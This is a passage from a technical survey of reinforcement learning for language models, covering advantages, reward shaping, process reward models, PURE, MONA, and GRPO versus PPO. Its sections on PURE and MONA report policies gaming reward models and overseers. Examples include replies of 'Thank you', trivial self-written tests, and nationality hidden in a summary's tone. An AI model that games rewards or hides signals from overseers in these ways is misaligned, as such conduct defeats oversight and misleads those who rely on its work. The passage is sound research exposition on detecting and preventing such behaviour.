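With exact advantages, this mistake does no harm. Every state has an action with an advantage of 0 and none with more, so the best achievable total is 0 from any state. The new Q-value is therefore

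Q(s, a) = A*(s, a) + γ · 0 = A*(s, a)

and the best actions stay the same for any γ. The policy could even skip reinforcement learning and simply take the highest-scoring action. When Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning on 100 small tasks, it learned faster from fitted advantages than from the true rewards, because each score shows at once whether an action was good.

A program that followed the advantage assumption made the comparisons in these experiments, so the results don't show how people judge. For evidence about people, Knox and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which the advantage assumption fitted real human choices better than the usual assumption did.

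### Small errors in a fitted advantage

Comparisons don't determine the constant added to the scores, so the best action in a state may score slightly above or below 0. In a task that can end, a positive shift can keep the policy from ever finishing, while a negative one can make it end the task as quickly as possible, even with a bad outcome.

Knox and colleagues found that they could predict this problem from loops, which are sequences of steps that return to their starting state. If any loop has a positive total score, the trained policy never finishes, and if every loop has a negative total, it always finishes. They compared policies trained on the summed scores with policies that just took the highest-scoring action. The two kinds of policy performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid tasks, and the loop rule correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those 75.

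One remedy is to extend some of the compared clips past the end of the episode, with steps in which nothing happens and the reward is 0. This moved the highest scores closer to 0 but did not bring them to 0.

The same argument suggests a new interpretation of RLHF for chatbots. Training usually maximizes the score of the next reply and ignores later turns of the conversation, which amounts to setting γ = 0 between turns. Ignoring later turns is correct if the score is an advantage, but hard to justify if it is a reward. Summing the scores over a whole conversation would be riskier. The reward model's zero point can differ from prompt to prompt, so a policy trained on the sum could raise its total by steering users towards prompts with a high zero point.

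### Goals mixed with mistaken beliefs

People's forecasts can also be wrong. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly, with a small penalty for each step. Clip A has a total penalty of 1 and ends at the left edge of a grid, while clip B has a total penalty of 2 and brings the robot closer to the treasure. The usual recipe predicts that people will choose A because its penalty is smaller. Someone who sees the left edge as a dead end would choose B, but someone who wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right would choose A. If the learner knows the real layout and assumes that this person chose the clip with the higher advantage, it infers that the left edge itself is rewarding.

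Marklund and Van Roy instead model a clip's score as

r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + V(end state)

where V is the person's own forecast, right or wrong. Training fits r and V together, and the developer keeps only r. The table shows when each method recovers the person's goal from unlimited comparisons:

| What people compare | Fit rewards only | Fit advantages | Fit rewards and a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
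| Reward inside the clip | Yes | Not reliably | Yes |
| Advantages | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
| Reward plus a forecast | Not reliably | Not reliably | Yes |

The failure in the bottom left corner is the most relevant to existing reward models. For example, suppose one action earns 0 and another earns 0.5. In a pair of one-step clips, the first action happens to lead to a state that the viewer values at 1, and the second to a state valued at −1. The totals are 1 and −0.5, so the viewer chooses the first clip 82% of the time. If such pairs are common enough, a model that fits only rewards learns that the first action earns more. This can happen even if the viewer's forecasts are accurate.

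In a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid, Marklund and Van Roy recovered the same reward from two simulated people who shared a goal but disagreed about whether the robot could pass through walls. They needed about 15,000 comparisons of very short clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the forecasts were larger relative to the rewards. It was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the forecasts then cancel. Pairing clips this way is an easy precaution when developers can choose which clips to show.

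### Adding a value as a difference

Exact advantages are harmless because of a more general result. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add to each step's reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted additions cancel except at the two ends:

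F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = −Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T)

Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step changes the return from a state s by −Φ(s) plus a term that depends on the final state. This second term fades away in a continuing task with γ below 1, and setting Φ to 0 at the end removes it in a task that ends. Every Q-value in a state then shifts by −Φ(s), which no action can change, so the best policy stays the same. When Φ = V*, the average of the new reward, r + γV*(s′) − V*(s), is the optimal advantage.

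Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example of what goes wrong without the subtraction. A bicycle loses 1 for each move and earns 100 at the goal. An extra reward of 3 for every move towards the goal is added to speed up learning. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still loses 1, so each round trip earns 1, and the bicycle earns the most by going back and forth forever without reaching the goal. A potential that rises by 3 with each position closer to the goal would also subtract 3 for moving back, so the round trip would lose 2, as it did originally. The same problem occurred in a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. The learner got a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

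Ng and colleagues also proved that any other addition to the reward can change the best policy, unless one makes further assumptions about the task. The potential doesn't have to be accurate. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose Q-values start at Φ. An error in the potential therefore acts like a poor starting point for the value model, which training can correct. However, the collapse of value models copied from reward models shows that this correction can come too late.

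### Correct steps and promising steps

Forecasts enter rewards more directly through process reward models, which score each step of a solution. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes two sources of training labels for these models. For the PRM800K dataset, people marked whether each step was correct. For Math-Shepherd, a program estimated the quality of each step by sampling continuations from that point. In the simplest version, the label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. This share estimates the unfinished solution's value under the model that wrote the continuations.

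The two labels can disagree. If a correct first step leads to difficult algebra, perhaps only two of eight continuations succeed, giving the step a label of 0.25. If the model usually corrects a certain arithmetic slip, a step containing that slip might get a label of 0.75.

Labels made from continuations also go out of date as the policy changes. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time after setting up an equation and 60% of the time after drawing a diagram. Training then improves its algebra, and the success rates rise to 90% and 70%. The old labels still rate the diagram higher, so they push the policy towards what is now the worse choice. A label for correctness doesn't depend on the policy in this way. But Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the reward model still has to score unfamiliar text as the policy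 moves away from the training data.

On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, a Math-Shepherd model scored 31.5, while two models trained on PRM800K scored 56.5 and 57.5. The models also differed in other ways, so the difference in their training labels may explain only part of the gap.

### Counting one forecast several times

Pan and colleagues give the standard training objective for step rewards as the expected sum of all the scores. If each score is a forecast of success, the sum counts the same success many times. Suppose the forecasts are perfectly accurate and the policy has a chance p of solving a problem. The forecast after each step then averages p over many attempts, so a solution with K steps earns about Kp, although it can succeed only once.

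Suppose the forecast before the first step is 0.5, and compare two solutions:

| Solution | Forecast after each step | Sum of forecasts | Last forecast minus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hesitant steps | 0.6 every time | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| Three decisive steps | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

Training on the sum favours the hesitant solution, even though it is less likely to be right.

Rewarding the change in the forecast at each step avoids the double counting, since these changes are a form of potential-based shaping. They add up to the last forecast minus the forecast before the first step, and that first forecast is the same for every solution to the problem. If a verifier checks the final answer, its result can replace the last forecast, and errors in the earlier forecasts then cancel from the total. Without a verifier, an error in the last forecast stays in the reward. The same applies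 to reward models that developers deliberately train as value estimates.

### Summed scores that favoured planning over solving

Summing scores causes problems even when the scores are not forecasts. Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K's correctness labels and used it to train language models on mathematics problems. When the scores were summed, the language models learned to write "thinking" steps, which analyse the problem and suggest an approach, without solving it.

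One example from their training shows why. The problem was to rotate one complex number around another. The model wrote three thinking steps and six solution steps, and got the wrong answer. The table shows the reward model's scores, the sum of each step's score and all later ones, and the corresponding return under Cheng and colleagues' alternative, worked out here with the setting they used in training:

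| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Summed return | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Return with the minimum | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The reward model correctly gave negative scores to the wrong steps. But the summed return is positive for the three thinking steps and negative for all six solution steps, so training makes thinking more likely and solving less likely. Stopping after the third step would have raised the total from 2.54 to 2.71.

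Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get 0. Developers already tend to use the lowest step score when they choose the best of several finished solutions, so training now pursues the same goal. The method only has to transform the scores before the usual code adds them up:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ · e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + e^(−r₂/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T))

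The fraction gives more weight to lower scores. As the temperature T approaches 0, the weight shifts entirely to the lowest-scoring step, so the sum approaches the minimum score. At T = 0.1, the value used in training, step 7 in the example gets 82% of the weight.

If each score lies between −1 and 1 and is off by at most ε, the minimum also stays between −1 and 1 and is off by at most ε, whereas a sum over 20 steps can range from −20 to 20 and be off by as much as 20ε. However, the lowest of several noisy scores is usually too low, which is the opposite of the bias in Q-learning. This bias grows with the number of steps, so noise alone slightly favors solutions with fewer steps.

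### What the minimum fixed and what it did not

Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 problems, using rewards from the reward model, a verifier, or both. In the combined version, only a tenth of the problems had known answers for the verifier to check. The main runs compared each answer with other answers to the same problem instead of using a value model, so errors in a learned value model can't explain the failures.

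On the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training with summed scores collapsed at step 25, with or without the verified answers. By step 80, the average test score had fallen to about 30, compared with 39.5 before training. Versions with the minimum remained stable for more than 200 steps, and they reached the same accuracy as verifier-only training in about 30% of the steps. The average scores on five mathematics tests were:

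| Model | Before training | Reward model only | Verifier only | Reward model and 10% verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The paper reports an average of 49.3 for the second model when it is trained with the reward model only, but the five scores it lists average 48.3. About 90% of that model's further gain from verified answers comes from one test, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. The gains of two to three points for the other two models are probably a better guide. All figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which biases them somewhat upward.

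The clearer benefit of the verified answers is stability. In every run that used the reward model alone, the policy eventually learned to exploit it. In one run this happened at step 270, when the reward model's score rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score can't reflect that no solution follows. Adding the verified answers prevented this, because a reply without a solution gets no reward from the verifier.

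Another exploit arose when Cheng and colleagues subtracted a baseline, the average step score, from every step, so that answers with more steps lost more in total. The code recognized steps by the blank lines between them, so the policy stopped writing blank lines and its whole solution counted as one step. Applying a baseline to each token instead of each step removed that incentive.

Verifying answers didn't prevent every failure. In a run with doubled process rewards, the policy began to produce long, repetitive answers that the verifier still marked as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Giving no reward to answers flagged by a repetition check helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the check missed.

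### Using the forecast once

In PURE, credit for an early step still depends on what happens later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that dependence. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the policy maximizes

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and the approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. No later reward passes back to the step. The sum resembles a Q-value, with the overseer's forecast in place of the value model's. Because training doesn't add up these sums over time, it counts each forecast only once.

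MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a high but undeserved reward later. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. An overseer model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learned to write trivial tests that even bad code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on hidden tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. Both versions used the same rewards, and the only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also used the reward for the code to train the test-writing step.

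In the second experiment, a language model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances less favorably for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA-trained models did not do this, and changing the stated nationality did not affect their decisions.

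Farquhar and colleagues also tried computing the approval by letting a frozen copy of a model finish the task and scoring the result. The hidden signals came back, because a summary whose tone influenced the frozen model earned a higher approval. This is close to how Math-Shepherd labels steps, and *MONA* rules out such labels for this reason. Sampled continuations measure what will score well, including any exploit that the sampling model can be led to complete, whereas under an overseer's forecast a plan earns credit only if the overseer expects it to work.

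MONA's main drawback is that it would have trouble learning good actions that no overseer would approve in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. If the approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, MONA provably does at least as well as the expert, but ordinary reinforcement learning can usually get more reward. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that need only one step, such as code that lists the expected outputs of the tests, or an action that directly misleads the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider better monitoring a more sensible first step.

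The approval can also be a learned model, which brings back reward-model errors. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this in a small grid world from the original paper, where a robot can block a camera and then collect a reward twice. In the original project's data, ordinary training led to this exploit in 91.5% of episodes, while MONA with exact approval produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting the exploit. In the best run, the robot never used the exploit, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. A robot that rarely completes anything also has few chances to use the exploit, so the experiment doesn't show whether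 a learned approval can preserve MONA's protection against it once the policy becomes competent.

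## Training without a value model

Some of the failures described so far can happen only in a system with a value model. Starting in 2024, many groups that trained language models removed the value model but kept the reward model or verifier. They judged each answer by comparing its reward with the rewards of other answers.

### Memory, simplicity and doubts about accuracy

One reason to train without a value model was to save memory. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, point out that PPO can need all four of its networks in memory at once. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, put the memory needed for the value model of a 7-billion-parameter policy at 112 GB, including the data its optimizer stores.

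Developers also doubted that value models were accurate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the best-known method without a value model. The paper notes that the reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on the company's reasoning model, adds that long reasoning makes this harder. The policy may later revise or contradict what it wrote first, so the final reward is hard to predict from the beginning of an answer.

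DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems. With λ = 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. With λ = 1, it did nearly as well, but DeepSeek preferred GRPO because it needs neither a second network nor a search for the right λ. Most of the open replication projects that *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists also chose GRPO, though a few kept PPO.

Ahmadian and colleagues had found a similar effect of λ in RLHF. As they lowered λ from 1 to 0, PPO's reward fell steadily. They argue that a pre-trained language model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, so its gradients are less noisy than those of an untrained robot policy, and accepting bias to reduce noise is a poor trade. They then compared several methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. The numbers are win rates against reference answers, in percent:

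| Method | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Value model as baseline only (λ = 1) | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| Average of past rewards as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Leave-one-out, two answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| Leave-one-out, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

On the Llama dialogue task, the step from PPO to λ = 1 accounts for 20 of the 32 points between the first row and the last, even though it keeps the value model. Much of the case against value models therefore applies only to bootstrapping from inaccurate ones. On the summaries, however, the same step accounts for less than 3 of 10 points. PPO's answers on the Llama task were also very short, averaging 16.5 tokens against 39.1 at λ = 1. This resembles the collapse in length that ByteDance later traced to faulty value estimates,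 but Ahmadian and colleagues did not look for the cause.

### Three ways to compare answers to one prompt

Suppose the policy writes G answers to a prompt, with rewards r₁ to r_G. The leave-one-out baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards)/(G − 1)

GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

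Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, also subtract the group mean but divide by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch, which may contain 1,024 answers to hundreds of prompts:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean)/(standard deviation of all such differences in the batch)

Suppose four answers score 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the batch's standard deviation is 2. The group mean is 1 and the group's standard deviation is √1.5, or about 1.22:

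| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 2.67 | 0 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| GRPO | 1.63 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| REINFORCE++ | 1.00 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

In all three methods, every token of an answer gets that answer's advantage.

Wei and colleagues show that including an answer's own reward in the group mean multiplies the average gradient by 1 − 1/G without changing its direction. In the example, the leave-one-out advantages are 4/3 times the differences from the group mean.

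Dividing by the group's standard deviation has larger effects. Hu and colleagues prove that it biases the estimate, because an unusual reward also raises the standard deviation it is divided by. In a group of four answers, no advantage can exceed √3, or about 1.73, whether the best answer beats the others by 3 points or 300. The proof doesn't apply to the leave-one-out method, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

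Small differences have the opposite problem, because GRPO enlarges them. If the four answers had scored 0.03, 0.01, 0 and 0, their GRPO advantages would be the same as before, while the other two methods would give advantages a hundred times smaller. When a reward model scores four equally good answers, the differences between the scores may be only its errors, which GRPO then enlarges. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) cites earlier work that called the results "illusory advantages". *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the same effect in groups where every attempt at a task failed and the attempts differed only in a tiny additional reward.

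The effect is milder with a verifier that gives only 0 or 1. Wei and colleagues calculate that in a group of up to 16 answers with mixed results, the standard deviation is between 0.24 and 0.5. Continuous rewards have no such lower limit. In one of their simulated tasks, the 95th percentile of the standard deviation eventually reached 300,000 times the 5th percentile. For this reason they also tested a variant, Dr. GRPO, that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

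*DeepSeekMath* notes that comparing answers to the same prompt suits reward models, because they learn from such comparisons. Subtracting the group mean also removes any offset the reward model adds to all answers to a given prompt. Hu and colleagues also have a version that uses one answer per prompt and subtracts the average of the whole batch. The offsets remain in that version and add noise, although they cancel on average.

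The noise did little visible harm. On a test of difficult chat prompts, the one-answer version scored 46.7, GRPO with four answers 46.8 and the leave-one-out method 44.6. The policy moved away from its starting point much faster under GRPO, and Hu and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking. But the methods applied the drift penalty differently, and GRPO's final score was no lower, so the faster drift is weak evidence of reward hacking. On competition problems that a model tried to solve by writing Python code, the version with group means averaged 24.1%, against 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO.

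### VinePPO's check on the value model

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the doubts about accuracy directly. They took solutions from PPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH and sampled 256 continuations from each step. They treated the share that ended correctly as the true value, an approach similar to Math-Shepherd's labeling.

The share of the value model's predictions that were within 0.05 of the truth started low and rose to about 65% during training. For most of the run, the value model did little better than chance at picking which of five sampled next steps had the highest true value. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the value model had memorized typical openings, but that later steps were too varied to memorize.

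The usual check, explained variance, had not revealed any of this. It was between 0.7 and 0.9 for the value models, which is normally a sign of good training. It was probably high because much of the variation in rewards is between easy and hard problems, and a value model can predict that variation without distinguishing better steps from worse ones.

Their method, VinePPO, replaces the value model with sampling. From each step of a solution the policy writes K extra continuations, nine by default, and their average reward is the estimated value:

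V̂(s) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K)/K

The advantage of a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and six of nine after it, every token in the step gets an advantage of about +0.33. The estimates are noisy but unbiased, and between 70% and 90% of them were within 0.05 of the true value. An average of nine successes and failures can't be within 0.05 of 0.5, so many of the true values were probably near 0 or 1.

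VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the leave-one-out method with both models and on both problem sets. The extra sampling made each update up to twice as slow for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. Even so, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in two-thirds of the total time with the larger model and one-third with the smaller. Knowing the value of individual steps therefore helped, as long as the values were accurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues had tuned PPO extensively, including λ, so careless settings don't explain the value model's failure. But their tests predate the value pretraining that ByteDance introduced for long reasoning in 2025.

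### Errors that disappear and errors that remain

Without a value model, the advantage contains no estimate of the next state's value, so the policy can't learn to exploit a mistake in one the way it did in the earlier example with the word "wait".

Errors in the reward model remain. Write each reward as true quality qᵢ plus an error eᵢ. The leave-one-out advantage is then

Aᵢ = (qᵢ − average of the other q) + (eᵢ − average of the other e)

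When each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other answers, an error they all share cancels, but differences between their errors remain in full. Suppose a reward model overrates a confident tone by 1 point. If one of four answers sounds confident, its advantage rises by 1 and each of the others' falls by a third of a point. Once all the answers sound confident, the error has no further effect, but nothing pushes the policy back toward a less confident tone.

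*STAR-GRPO* (2026) points out that one unsupported reward distorts the baseline for the whole group. If three honest answers score 2, 2 and 1 and a fourth scores 10 through a trick, the mean is 3.75 and even the best honest answers get negative advantages. The paper proposes assessing each answer in two ways to estimate how reliable its reward is, then shrinking the updates from unreliable groups.

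The other drawback is that all the tokens of an answer share one advantage. As *PAPO* (2026) notes, a rigorous derivation and a lucky guess earn the same reward if both end in the right answer. Likewise, when a solution has nine good steps and one fatal error, training makes all ten steps less likely. Good steps appear more often in correct solutions, so these errors average out over many answers and add noise rather than bias. Groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong provide no signal. In one run that *PAPO* describes, the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% as the model improved.

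*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that gives different tokens different advantages. A token's advantage is the sum of a process reward model's normalized scores from that token's step onwards. Summing step scores causes the same problems with or without a value model, so this version has them too.

### Splitting the gradient's error into alignment and noise

By 2026 several groups had reported, usually from tests at a single batch size, that PPO with a better value model could beat GRPO. In November 2026, Wei and colleagues published a comparison of more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, that examined when each method is preferable.

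Their explanation concerns the true policy gradient g, the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Each method estimates g from a batch of B attempts, and two numbers describe the estimate:

- The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between the average estimate and g. It is 1 if the estimate points the right way on average, and bootstrapping from a faulty value model lowers it.
- The noise scale ν is the variance of the estimate from a single attempt, divided by the squared length of the average estimate.

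They look at direction because common optimizers largely ignore the gradient's length. The cosine between one batch's estimate and g is then, on average, approximately

c/√(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch shrinks ν/B towards zero, but the cosine can't rise above c.

Suppose PPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 1,000, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000. With 256 attempts per batch, PPO's expected cosine is 0.41 and GRPO's is 0.25. With 65,536 attempts, they are 0.89 and 0.97. Setting the two expressions equal gives the batch size at which the methods cross:

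B* = (c_PPO² ν_GRPO − c_GRPO² ν_PPO)/(c_GRPO² − c_PPO²)

In this example B* is about 11,800. If PPO relied less on its value model, so that c = 0.98 and ν = 2,000, B* would rise to about 46,500, and GRPO would be only very slightly better than PPO beyond that point.

Longer tasks can also make the gradient estimate noisier. Wei and colleagues show that if each attempt earns one reward between 0 and 1, the upper bound on the variance of a plain policy-gradient estimate grows in proportion to the number of actions. GRPO should therefore need larger batches for longer tasks.

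They tested this account on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and running with the two-legged HalfCheetah. They used about two million attempts to approximate g closely. The formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum. On HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every checkpoint from update 500 onwards, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. As HalfCheetah's episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032. On the pendulum, it rose from 13 to 533 as episodes grew longer.

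### Results for control, mathematics and terminal tasks

In the training runs, PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective but computed advantages differently. PPO trained its value model on Monte Carlo returns and its policy with the length-dependent λ described earlier. It bootstrapped heavily at α = 0.1, less at 0.5 and least at 1.5. The table gives the batch size from which GRPO led or, if the two ended level, from which PPO no longer led. "PPO" means that PPO still led at the largest batch tested. A difference counted as a lead only if it exceeded twice the standard error.

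| Task | PPO with α = 0.1 | PPO with α = 0.5 | PPO with α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO from 4,096 | Level from 16,384 | PPO |
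| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO | PPO |
| Mathematics | GRPO from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Terminal tasks | Not tested | Level from 2,048 | Level from 2,048 |

The mathematics runs trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 problems. In the terminal tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model worked in a computer's command line for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests scored the result. The average test scores were:

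| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

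Heavy bootstrapping helped with small batches and hurt with large ones, as the account predicts. GRPO overtook PPO with heavy bootstrapping (α = 0.1) in six of the seven settings, but overtook PPO with lighter bootstrapping only in the shorter control tasks. In the control tasks, PPO's scores without bootstrapping (λ = 1) differed from its scores with α = 1.5 by at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its remaining lead there must have come mostly from using the value model as a baseline.

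### When the value model repays its cost

PPO also has to train its value model, so PPO and GRPO runs with equal scores and batch sizes don't necessarily use equal compute. Wei and colleagues estimated the time each run needed on Nvidia's H100 chips. In the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and a batch of 128 took 91 GPU-hours and scored about as well as GRPO with a batch of 512, which took 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of value-model pretraining shared by all the PPO runs. Even with all 50 hours added, this PPO run would take less than half as many GPU-hours as the GRPO run.

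With large budgets, the order reversed. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18–29% less computation. In mathematics, GRPO with a batch size of 1,024 achieved the highest average score and used less computation than any run with a larger batch. Value models may become more attractive as tasks get longer, because generating attempts already took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in the terminal tasks.

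The terminal results are the least certain, because each version was trained only once. Their standard errors come from repeated tests of the same trained model, so part of PPO's lead of up to 5.9 points could be due to chance in training.

The value models also received information that the policy did not. They received the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks. Wei and colleagues repeated the mathematics runs with α = 1.5 and a value model without this information. Its explained variance at the last token was 0.53, compared with 0.97, yet test accuracy differed by no more than 0.3 points. They report no such check for the terminal tasks or for heavier bootstrapping, where value errors matter more. In the control tasks, the value model received the reward earned so far. PPO could therefore subtract past rewards, which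 the current action can't affect, while GRPO compared only the totals. This difference may explain some of PPO's lead in long episodes.

The batch sizes at which PPO and GRPO score equally may not carry over to other set-ups. Wei and colleagues kept the learning rates fixed and gave all runs of a task the same number of updates, so runs with larger batches saw more data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, recommend comparing runs after equal numbers of answers and raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. When they doubled GRPO's batch without raising the rate, it needed 67% more answers to reach the same score. In Wei and colleagues' runs, PPO and GRPO still had equal data at each batch size, but a better learning rate for large batches could change the batch size at which they score equally.

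None of these runs used a learned reward model. If they had, larger batches would also have trained the policy more precisely toward the reward model's errors.

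## Measuring and repairing the value model

A value model is worth using only if its predictions are accurate enough to help the policy, and the VinePPO experiments showed that the usual check can miss large errors. By 2026 researchers had several ways to find such errors and several to reduce them. Most of this work used verifiers instead of reward models, so errors in a learned reward had little effect on the results.

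### Explained variance

Explained variance compares the value model's predictions V with the returns G that the policy went on to earn:

explained variance = 1 − Var(G − V)/Var(G)

Suppose four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the value model predicted 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The returns have a variance of 0.25 and the prediction errors have a variance of 0.1, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.1/0.25 = 0.6. Perfect predictions would give 1, and the same prediction for every answer would give 0. Reversing the order of the predictions would give −1, and explained variance has no lower limit.

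Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, split this number into its sources. Let S be the variance of the true values, E the variance of the value model's errors, and N the variance that luck adds to the returns when the true value is fixed. Then Var(G) = S + N and Var(G − V) = E + N, so

explained variance = (S − E)/(S + N)

The sign shows whether the value model's errors vary less than the differences it is meant to predict. The size is harder to interpret because it also depends on the task. If the policy solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, then before the first token S is 0.16 and N is 0.09, and a perfect value model scores 0.64. It would score 0 if the policy solved every problem half the time.

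Explained variance also ignores any constant error, so subtracting 5 from every prediction leaves it unchanged. Yet when λ is below 1, predictions that are too low before the end can make stopping early look attractive. The VinePPO experiments showed that a value model can have high explained variance and still fail to distinguish good steps from bad ones. And if the code uses bootstrapped targets as the returns, explained variance partly measures how well the value model's predictions match its own estimates.

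### Sampling many continuations from one point

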